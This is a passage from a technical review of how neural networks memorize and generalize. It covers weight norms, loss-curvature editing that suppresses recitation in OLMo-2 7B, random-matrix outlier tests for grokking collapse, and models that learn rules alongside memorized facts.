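Truong and colleagues saw this in a transformer with one attention layer. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization varied by 15 to 17% across training sets of different sizes, while the norm of the output weights, which come after the last LayerNorm and set the logit scale, varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the output weights at a higher norm made generalization take at most about twice as long, and doing the same to earlier weights had a similar effect. Without LayerNorm, the total norm again had a strong influence. With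 the norm at 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times its normal value, the transformer took 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps to generalize, a much steeper increase than in the simpler networks.

### Reading the norm of one trained network

A network's weight norm can't be judged high or low without knowing the task and training settings. In Truong and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, networks of the same design that were free to change their norm generalized at a norm near 55 when trained modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1. They generalized at about 49 with a weight decay of 3, and at about 67 when the task was addition modulo 97. For networks with LayerNorm, the total norm is the wrong measure even when the task and settings are known.

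Reference runs could provide the missing scale. If many networks with the same design and settings generalize at a norm near 55, one that is still at 75 late in training probably hasn't generalized yet. Someone would first have to test the reference runs on held-out examples to find the ones that generalize, and the comparison would apply only to that design, task and training method. It would fail for Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues' networks, whose norm grew as the networks generalized.

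Dividing the weight norm by the size of the logits would give a measure closer to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. But their memorizing and generalizing networks overlapped on this measure, and which kind is more efficient depends on the number of training examples.

Even with the right reference runs, the norm does not always distinguish a memorizing network from a generalizing one. In the experiments that held the norm fixed, the networks still went from memorizing their training data to answering at least 90% of unseen sums correctly.

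## Loss curvature and the spectra of weight matrices

Unlike the weight norm, loss curvature measures how precisely a network's weights have to stay where training left them. Take a network with only two weights and the training loss

L = 25(w₁ + w₂)² + ¼(w₁ − w₂)²

The loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = 0. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss to 1, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it only to 0.01. The curvature in a direction is the second derivative of the loss along it, which is 100 for the first direction and 1 for the second. The Hessian is a square grid of all the second derivatives. For larger networks too, its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions like the two above, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

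Storing an example seems to require precise weights, and several studies have found unusually high curvature around memorized examples. But comparing curvature between networks can mislead, because rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing any output. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead compared directions in weight space within a single network. They found that recitation of training text relies mostly on the flat (low-curvature) directions, which seems to contradict the earlier studies.

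### Sharp for one example, flat on average

We can resolve the contradiction by distinguishing the curvature of one example's loss from the average over many examples. Suppose a network has memorized 100 of its 1,000 training examples. Every example's loss has a curvature of 1 along the same shared direction. Each memorized example's loss also has a curvature of 50 along a separate direction that affects no other example's loss.

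For a memorized example, the private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one. When curvature is averaged over the 1,000 training examples, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has only 50/1,000 = 0.05, one-twentieth as much. The 100 private directions together contribute 5 to the total curvature, five times as much as the shared direction, so a measure of total curvature would not reveal that each private direction is now flatter than the shared one.

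Averaging dilutes the private directions, because no example can contribute a negative amount to the version of curvature that Merullo and colleagues compute. Their statement that these directions "largely cancel" in the average is therefore less accurate.

The same arithmetic suggests that repeating a passage raises the average curvature of its private direction. If 20 of the 1,000 examples are copies of one passage, that curvature is 1, the same as for the shared direction.

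### Ordering the components of a weight matrix

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

Let a be the vector of activations entering a weight matrix W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. If we change W slightly by adding a multiple of uvᵀ, where v is an input direction and u an output direction, the loss changes at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The Fisher information along this component is the average of the squared rate, (u·g)²(v·a)². If the labels used to compute g are drawn from the model's own predictions, this equals the average curvature, and the method needs no correct answers. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

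curvature along uvᵀ ≈ average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

Two much smaller matrices are then enough: G, the average of ggᵀ, and A, the average of aaᵀ. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the component uᵢvⱼᵀ has curvature λᵢμⱼ. Any weight matrix W is a sum of these components with coefficients uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

To edit a matrix, Merullo and colleagues rank its components by curvature, λᵢμⱼ, keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. If G has eigenvalues 8 and 2 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 24, 8, 6 and 2, which add up to 40. If the chosen share is 60%, only the first component is kept, because 24 is 60% of 40.

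### Recitation in OLMo-2 7B

Merullo and colleagues computed G and A from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, a smaller relative of the model that Cooper and colleagues tested. They also collected passages from OLMo-2 7B's training data for which the model, given a 64-token prompt, reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly.

The researchers first checked whether memorized text uses the flat directions more than other text does. In the activations entering the feed-forward part of layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text. The sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. These are averages over many passages, and gaps of this size don't mean a single passage can be classified reliably.

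They then removed the flat components from three later layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in the matrices they edited. The table compares this edit with two alternatives. The first removes the components with the smallest singular values, which contribute least to the matrix regardless of the data. The second, BalancedSubnet, needs a list of memorized passages to train a mask that switches off individual weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

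| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flat components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The researchers tuned the edits without using any of the quotations or the training passages in the table. BalancedSubnet suppressed text similar to that in its training list but not the quotations, whereas removing flat components suppressed both.

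Removing small singular values worked about as well, however, and that method doesn't use curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular values may line up with the main directions of the activations, but they did not test this directly. In a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature method was better on the quotations. The model recited 27.7% of them after the curvature method and 39.6% after small singular values were removed. The results for the larger model show that recitation depends on components the model can mostly do without, and that these components can be found without using curvature.

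The method also depends partly on labels, because the researchers chose which layers to edit by checking the effect on known memorized passages. It doesn't erase the text completely either. Perturbing the prompts doubled the average length of memorized text that the edited model still reproduced, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model also still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, though it could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. This difference would make sense if very frequent text has sharper directions, as the arithmetic above suggests, but a few prompts can't establish that.

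### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106% of the original model's on tests of logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions that come with a source text, 74 to 86% on questions that require recalling facts without one, and 66 to 74% in mathematics.

The edited model did worse at mathematics mostly because it made arithmetic errors. On one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a multi-step arithmetic test fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its score on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Its recall of rare facts fell more than its recall of common ones. Accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy in naming the largest cities of countries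 hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other inputs use. In the second case, arithmetic would generalize even though it depends on flat directions. Low average curvature indicates that few examples depend on a component, which can be true of both a stored passage and a specialized rule.

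### Random labels in vision transformers

In a cleaner test using random labels, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. In its last layer, the tenth of directions with the highest loss curvature responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to randomly labelled ones. Stronger weight decay generally increased such differences.

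Removing flat components from the first and last feed-forward layers reduced the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network gave 66.5% of the randomly labeled images their true label, up from 10.5%. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained without random labels. Removing small singular values suppressed the random labels equally well but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and raised validation accuracy only to 67.8%. Curvature had a clear advantage over singular values here, unlike in the 7B language model.

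### Which layers and which data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the averaging argument on networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, to 100% training accuracy on two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One had 500 added images of random noise with random labels, and the other had wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the k sharpest directions, and increased k step by step.

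With 45 directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as it ever did but got less than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, so no number of directions separated them. The first-layer result may partly reflect how the images look. Noise has no edges or surfaces, so even a layer that had memorized nothing would respond to it differently than to photographs.

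The mislabelled images avoid this problem because they are ordinary photographs. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the sharpest directions of the first layer, the network gave these images their true labels well above chance, although it still gave some of them the wrong labels. For the network as a whole, the sharpest directions favoured the true labels only when the Fisher information was computed from correctly labelled images. When mislabelled images were included, the separation between true and wrong labels was visible only in individual layers. The whole-network method is therefore of little help in finding wrong labels, since it needs a sample already known to be correctly labelled.

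They also measured how many examples contribute to each direction. If cᵢ is the curvature of example i along a direction and n is the number of examples, the participation ratio is

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

The measure is 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, it fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs contributed most to the sharpest directions and noise images to the flattest, as expected from the averaging argument. In the network trained with wrong labels, however, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature.

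The network evidently stored even the noise images partly in directions they shared with one another. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed.

Their theoretical model shows how removing flat directions can also destroy useful features. It is a linear regression in which each example has r informative inputs and d random "barcode" inputs, which carry no information about the true label but help identify the example. Some labels are wrong, and the regression uses the barcodes to fit them. With n examples and a total label noise of s², deleting the barcode part after training lowers the test error by

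s² · d/(n − r − d − 1)

This has the same form as the added error from fitting noise below the interpolation threshold in the previous section. With 1,000 examples and 10 informative inputs, the gain is 0.11s² for 100 barcode inputs and 1.02s² for 500.

In a real network, the barcodes aren't identified in advance, so the edit has to rely on the ordering of directions. In the model, each barcode input has a variance of 1, and the ordering separates an informative input from the barcodes only if the informative input's variance is above 1 + √(d/(n − r)). For 500 barcode inputs, this threshold is 1.71. Informative inputs below the threshold mix with the barcodes, so removing the flat directions also removes some of the information those inputs carry. If few labels are wrong, it is best to remove no directions at all.

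### Curvature in the inputs

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the image's pixels instead of the model's weights, using the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 4,096 images from ImageNet, and on either 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. To see when the models began to copy, they generated 10,000 images at a time and counted an image as memorized if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

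The average curvature on training images rose along with copying, but it started rising before any copying began. Comparing it with the average curvature on held-out images gave a clearer signal. In the face models, the two averages stayed close until copying began to accelerate, then separated. The loss on held-out ImageNet images kept falling throughout, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the change.

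Sule and colleagues propose using the relative gap between the two curvatures to decide when to stop training, without generating thousands of images. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already memorizing heavily. They acknowledge that locating the onset of memorization would require a better statistic, and that two datasets provide limited evidence.

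The measure did not work for single images. Once a model was memorizing heavily, it reproduced every training image, some much more often than others, but an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared. Sule and colleagues therefore turned to a leave-one-out comparison like Feldman's. Under several assumptions about the model and its training, they proved an upper limit on how much leaving out an image changes the loss on it. Apart from a constant and terms that should be smaller, the limit is

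(3/2)κd²

where d is the distance to the nearest other training image and κ is the image's curvature in a model trained without it. An isolated image in a sharply curved region can therefore have a high memorization score, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee that it does. Computing κ also requires training a second model, which a practical signature should avoid.

The idea was tested by training models without the ten most copied images. For most of training, the curvature at those images roughly followed the loss difference. Near the end, the curvature rose while the loss difference kept falling, so the relationship no longer held when overfitting was most severe.

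### Curvature before grokking

In the grokking experiment of Han and colleagues, relative flatness changed only when the network began to generalize. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, reports a change that comes earlier. Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97 and measured whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, and another copy takes them in the opposite order. If the loss surface is a flat slope, both copies end up at the same point. On a curved surface they usually don't. The commutator defect is

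D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights for the two orders, g_A and g_B are the gradients, and η is the step size.

The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. For small steps, its numerator is approximately η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches and H_A and H_B are the Hessians. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, while the denominator contains two. Halving both gradients without changing the curvature therefore doubles the defect, so it can rise after a network has fitted its training data just because the gradients have become small.

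Networks trained on four of the operations grokked, with three runs per operation. In all twelve runs, the defect passed ten times its early level 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But it also passed that threshold in every run on two other operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, which never generalized, so the threshold doesn't separate the two groups. The defect eventually reached at least 513 times its early level in the networks that grokked and at most 47 times in those that did not. Xu admits that this difference is visible only in retrospect, because the curves overlap early in training.

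Lower learning rates lengthened the time between the defect passing the threshold and the network generalizing. At the lowest rate, the defect passed the threshold within the first 5% of the time to generalization. Because this warning comes so early and also occurs in networks that never generalize, it is of limited use for predicting when generalization will happen.

Xu also tried to trigger grokking by pushing the weights along the directions in which the two orders disagreed. The pushes were up to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step, but all 27 runs generalized at about the usual time. When Xu removed all of the gradient outside the 16 main directions in which the weights had been moving, no network generalized, but the same happened with 16 random directions. Removing only three-quarters of the gradient outside the main directions delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps,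 while doing the same with random directions had almost no effect.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. In a network with 290,000 weights, sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the control shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor, and the training method, AdamW, largely compensates for uniform shrinking.

Xu links the rise in the defect to the singular values of the attention matrices. Shortly before the rise, the two largest values became nearly equal, so small changes could rotate the corresponding directions. One value then became dominant, and the network generalized. In one run on addition, the two values were closest at step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, one value was dominant by step 2,800, and the network generalized at step 3,100.

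### Random matrices as a baseline

Singular values, like the weight norm, require no data, but a list of them means little without a baseline. Random matrix theory provides one.

For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, let X = WᵀW/N. The eigenvalues of X, which form its spectrum, are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². According to the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967, the eigenvalues of a very large matrix of this kind then follow a fixed distribution between

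σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

With σ² = 1, a matrix with 784 rows and 200 columns should have eigenvalues between about 0.25 and 2.27, and a square matrix between 0 and 4. The largest eigenvalue of a finite matrix varies slightly around the upper limit, so an eigenvalue counts as an outlier when it is well above that limit.

Trained layers usually have outliers because training arranges the weights in patterns. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, remove these patterns by shuffling all the entries of a layer's weight matrix. They then compare the shuffled matrix's spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law and call any remaining outliers correlation traps. They use WeightWatcher, a program that Martin develops, so independent tests of the method would be especially useful.

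Shuffling preserves only the values of the weights, so a trap must come from those values. A standard result about random matrices implies that a single weight in an N × M matrix produces an outlier if it is more than about (NM)^¼ times the typical size, which is about 20 times for a 784 × 200 matrix. When Prakash and Martin drew entries at random from a layer's list of weights, with repeats allowed, they found nearly the same number of outliers as with shuffling, which confirms that the arrangement plays no part.

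They argue that the traps are more than a few large weights. In one network with about 38 outliers, zeroing that many of the largest weights still left about 23 outliers. But these presumably come from the next-largest weights, since subtracting each layer's mean made little difference and shuffling leaves no other pattern that could produce them. The method is essentially a test for too many unusually large weights.

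### Losing generalization after grokking

Prakash and Martin applied the test to networks trained long after they had grokked. One was a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 10 million steps without weight decay. It fitted the images, later learned to classify new ones, and eventually lost much of that ability. Its test accuracy fell to about 50% while its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They call this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking of Varma and colleagues because the training set stays the same.

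The first layer of this network had no outliers before the network generalized or when its test accuracy was highest, but it had nine after the collapse. A transformer trained on modular addition followed the same pattern. The table gives averages for each stage.

| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outliers per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalizing | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Generalizing | 100% | 97% | 0 |
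| After the collapse | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

The test therefore distinguishes two stages that have similar training and test accuracy. It can't be used to tell a network that has only memorized its training data from one that has learned the rule, because neither has outliers.

Outliers also don't perfectly separate networks that still generalize from those that have collapsed. In a control experiment on MNIST, networks that still generalized had 2.3 outliers on average, compared with 34 after the collapse. Weight decay reduced both the number of outliers and the loss of accuracy. In one set of MNIST runs, the weight norm, a simpler measure, also increased after the collapse, from an average of 16.8 to 27.6.

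### Harmful, useful and inert outliers

An outlier is not always harmful. Prakash and Martin show this with a linear regression, based on work by Li and Sonthalia, in which the inputs have 1 + γ times as much variance along one direction as along the others. There are c input dimensions for each training example. In large samples, the direction produces a visible outlier if γ is above √c. If the direction is relevant to the answer, its extra variance raises the test error when γ is below c(c − 2) and lowers it when γ is above that. With c = 4, for example, γ = 5 and γ = 10 both produce outliers, but γ = 5 raises the error and γ = 10 lowers it.

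In trained networks, Prakash and Martin estimate an outlier's influence by removing it from the shuffled matrix, undoing the shuffle and running the edited network on random inputs. They compare the edited and original networks' output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The rank correlation between this divergence and the change in test error was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.90 on modular addition and 0.71 for a larger transformer trained to combine facts.

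The score ranks outliers by how much they affect the output, but it can't show whether the effect is good or bad. Prakash and Martin need labelled test data to determine that. They call an outlier harmful if removing it lowers the test error, useful if removing it raises the error, and inert if the error barely changes. The ranking can still help researchers decide which outliers to examine first.

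Removing outliers during further training recovered part of the lost accuracy. A collapsed MNIST network had a test accuracy of 50.3%, and 3,000 more epochs of ordinary training raised it only to 50.8%. Removing the outliers during those epochs raised it to 64.5%. Editing the largest weights instead, which requires no spectral analysis, raised it to 58.9%, more than half of that improvement.

### The power-law exponent

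An earlier WeightWatcher measure uses the spectrum of the unshuffled matrix. In many trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α), so a smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are more common. According to the theory behind the tool, an α of 2 is ideal, values above about 5 or 6 indicate that the layer is still close to random, and values below 2 indicate overfitting.

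Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tracked α in the MNIST network. Averaged over two layers, it was 4.0 before generalization, 2.9 when the network generalized best and 1.1 after the collapse. This order fits the theory, but α was not at the ideal value of 2 when the network generalized best. The second layer had an α of 2.9 before the network generalized, which matches the two-layer average at its best stage, so that value alone would not distinguish the two stages.

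The exponent α was less reliable on modular addition. The power law extended over the whole spectrum instead of just its upper end, which made α hard to estimate, and the collapse raised α instead of lowering it. Prakash and Martin therefore treat α as a secondary signal and rely mainly on the outliers that remain after shuffling.

Prakash and Martin also looked for those outliers in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found many in both. They have not tested how removing the outliers affects the models' answers. Large weights can have causes other than overfitting, so without such a test nobody can tell which of these outliers are harmful, useful or inert.

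## Networks that memorize and generalize at once

Some networks in the previous sections memorized and generalized at the same time. Jermyn's toy autoencoder stored a repeated example alongside four ordinary features, and the weight components of OLMo-2 7B ranged from those used mostly for recitation to those used mostly for reasoning. Yet most proposed signatures give a single result for a whole network. Several research groups have tested whether this makes sense by training networks on tasks that require both a rule and stored exceptions to it.

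### Rule neurons and exception neurons

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers (about 1,650) with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all of its training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all of the held-back sums right.

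Each hidden neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one for the first input, one for the second and one for the possible answers. The neuron adds the weights for its two inputs, squares the sum and multiplies the result by its answer weights. In a known exact solution, all three lists are waves of the same frequency. For inputs m and n, the square of cos(wm + a) + cos(wn + b) contains the term cos(w(m + n) + a + b). Multiplying this term by the answer weight cos(wq + a + b) gives ½cos(w(m + n − q)) plus a term that still depends on the phases a and b. The phases differ randomly between neurons, so the terms that contain them cancel across a wide layer, leaving the same score that the Clock algorithm gives to candidate answer q.

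A neuron that serves the rule should therefore have weights concentrated at one frequency. To measure this, Doshi and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to each list and computed the inverse participation ratio

IPR = Σⱼ |aⱼ|⁴ / (Σⱼ |aⱼ|²)²

where aⱼ is the strength of Fourier component j. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength, 1/2 if two share it equally, and 1/97 if all 97 do. A neuron's score is the average over its three lists.

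In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers, the neurons' scores formed two separate groups. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network gradually lost the wrong answers but still got the held-back sums and the correctly labelled training sums right. When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, it lost the rule and kept the wrong answers. The two groups of neurons evidently had largely separate functions.

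Weight decay changed the balance between them. At a strength of 15, almost all neurons had high scores, and the network gave the true answer even to sums with wrong training labels. Its training accuracy was therefore about 65%, while its test accuracy was 100%. At a strength of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

Batch normalization could also make the network ignore the wrong answers, but the low-scoring neurons remained. The network had only reduced their output, so the scores alone would have suggested memorization that no longer affected its answers. The method also requires knowing that the rule consists of waves. On a task with a different rule, a neuron that helps carry out the rule could still score low.

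A network that fails to generalize can still contain much of the correct rule. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they did not generalize. Their weights still largely followed the phase relation of the exact solution, in which the answer's phase is the sum of the two input phases. Idealized networks built from the extracted phases reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks. Part of this accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge of the solution, because they built its form into the idealized networks.

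### Exceptions that depend on the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found no such clean division in small transformers. For one task, they trained a transformer on ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, using 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. The transformer first learned to add, and at that stage it gave the correct answers even to the mislabelled sums. It memorized the wrong answers only later.

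A network that had memorized wrong answers to mislabelled sums still partly computed the true ones. Du and colleagues applied the network's output weights to its intermediate layers to see which first digit each layer favoured. For mislabelled sums, the second layer favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10%. The next layer favoured the true digit about 0% of the time and the memorized digit about 100%.

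In another task, the transformer answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" by combining two facts. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the hidden vectors, the network also became worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, though the effect on correct reasoning was larger. A lookup table could store those wrong answers without representing the mentor.

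Some individual neurons also served both memorization and generalization. One responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. During memorization it kept this general pattern, but its activation for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the network output the false answer 6108 instead of 7564. Removing the neuron would therefore damage the general rule for addition as well as the memorized exception. Restoring the upper layers' activations from before memorization separated the two, but this requires a saved copy of the earlier network.

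The network of Doshi and colleagues has only one hidden layer, so it has no intermediate answer that later layers could override. This may explain why its exceptions needed separate neurons. The share of wrong labels also differed, at 35% compared with 5%, and neither team tested which difference matters.

### Rules and facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculated when one model can both learn a rule and memorize facts well. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of w⋆·x for a fixed list of weights w⋆. Otherwise the label is an arbitrary fact, +1 or −1 at random. The training set contains n = αd examples and doesn't mark which ones are facts.

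These training data are the same as in a standard problem with noisy labels, but here the model has to both apply the rule to new inputs and recall every fact. A linear model can't do both well. Even if it finds w⋆ exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, and weakening the penalty on its weights improves its recall but makes it less accurate on new inputs.

Farné and colleagues showed with random feature models that spare capacity lets a model memorize and generalize at once. With enough features, such a model can fit every fact, and adding more features improves the combinations of recall and generalization it can reach. At infinite width, the model becomes kernel regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to each training example. The similarity between inputs x and x′ is a function K(ρ), where ρ = x·x′/d.

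When d is large, two different inputs have a ρ close to 0, while an input compared with itself has a ρ of about 1. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

One quantity is the strength of the linear similarity between different inputs, which lets the network apply the rule to new cases. The other is the extra similarity that an example has only with itself.

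Leaving aside the constant K(0), the table of similarities between training examples is roughly μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, where X has one row per example and I is the identity matrix. Training with squared error and a weight penalty λ adds λI. A new input has only the linear similarity to the training examples, so its prediction is that of a linear model with a penalty of λ + μ⋆², which restrains the learned rule. On the training examples, the μ⋆² term also lets the model store individual labels, and with λ close to zero the model reproduces them exactly.

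Farné and colleagues derived the penalty that gives the lowest error on new inputs:

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, λ can be close to zero, and the model recalls every fact while generalizing as well as any of these kernels can with squared error. When facts make up 10% of the data, this requires μ⋆²/μ₁² to be 0.94. The ratio is 0.36 for a kernel based on ReLU and 0.09 for one based on erf. Both need an additional penalty from λ to generalize best, and erf needs a larger one, so they fail to recall some facts. If the ratio is above 0.94, the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

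With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. With more data, its error shrinks more slowly than the minimum, as α^(−1/2) rather than 1/α. With the hinge loss, another common choice for classification, no kernel reaches both optima at once.

Farné and colleagues then tested networks that learn their own features. They took 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 cars random labels. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted only the output weights with different penalties. With random features, the output weights that best classified new cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels. Features learned by a two-layer network reduced this share, and with features from a four-layer network, the weights that best classified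 new cats and dogs also reproduced every car label.

Depth alone may not explain the improvement, because the test is easier in one respect than the theoretical model, where facts and rule examples look alike. In the test, a network can recognize cars as a separate kind of image and store their labels without disrupting how it tells cats from dogs.

### Order without a rule

Networks can form orderly representations even of facts that don't follow from any rule. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorize a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. In their main graph, many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. No link can be inferred from the others, and the network learned each one as an isolated fact, with one node as input and a neighbouring node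 as the answer.

The network also trained on some of the paths. Given the last node of a path, it had to name the first node after the centre. A network that stored the links in a lookup table would have to trace up to ten links back without writing down any intermediate steps, which should be extremely hard to learn by gradient descent. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the networks could name the first node for paths they had never seen as a whole, in some cases with 100% accuracy.

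The first and last nodes of a path had similar embeddings, even though they never appeared together in the link examples. The network could therefore find the first node by choosing the one whose embedding was closest to the last node's. This arrangement also emerged when the network trained only on single links. Further training on just the first step then gave high accuracy on unseen paths.

In a lookup table, the score for nodes u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the embeddings Φ can be random and the matrix W stores the links. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v), so the embeddings themselves have to reflect the graph. They tested several obvious reasons for a network to prefer the second form:

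- Lack of capacity is not the reason, at least on small graphs. With the embeddings frozen at random values, the same networks could still store every link.
- The lookup table is easier to find. In a small graph, it formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
- The geometry isn't much simpler either. For sparse graphs such as these, a lookup table needs at most about twice as many bits.

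Their proposed cause is a spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour certain eigenvectors of the graph. Let A be the table of links, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D list each node's number of links on its diagonal. If we give every node u a value x_u, then

xᵀ(A − D)x = −Σ (x_u − x_v)², summed over all links

The top eigenvectors of A − D therefore change as little as possible from one node to its neighbour. The first is constant and carries no information, but the next few vary slowly across the whole graph and so reflect its overall layout. When the nodes form a closed loop, the second and third eigenvectors are one full cosine wave and one full sine wave around the loop, and plotting them against each other gives a ring.

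A two-layer network without room for a lookup table learned such a two-dimensional embedding of a loop, even though it had 100 dimensions and no weight decay. The lower eigenvectors gradually faded from its embeddings while the updates along the top ones fell to zero. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial proof of this, and it can't explain why deeper networks learn a geometry when they could also use a lookup table. Transformer embeddings were less orderly, which the researchers suspect reflects a mixture of the two kinds of memory.

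A ring in a network's embeddings could therefore come from memorizing which items are neighbours, so it doesn't prove that the network learned a rule such as modular addition. The order can still be useful, as the unseen paths show, but it may come from how training combines separate facts. The experiments used artificial graphs and fairly small networks, so they don't show how much of the order in large language models arises this way.

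### Expansion and compression in language models

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the hidden vectors of the open OLMo-2 and Pythia models through their initial training on large amounts of text. They measured how many dimensions the vectors effectively use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

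where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an effective rank of about 2.6, compared with 4 for equal shares.

The training loss fell steadily, but the effective rank dropped quickly at the start, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. To measure memorization, Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a program that finds the longest matching stretch of preceding text in the training data and counts what came next. In the Pythia models, agreement with this program peaked late in the period when the rank was growing, then levelled off. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came afterwards, while the rank was shrinking.

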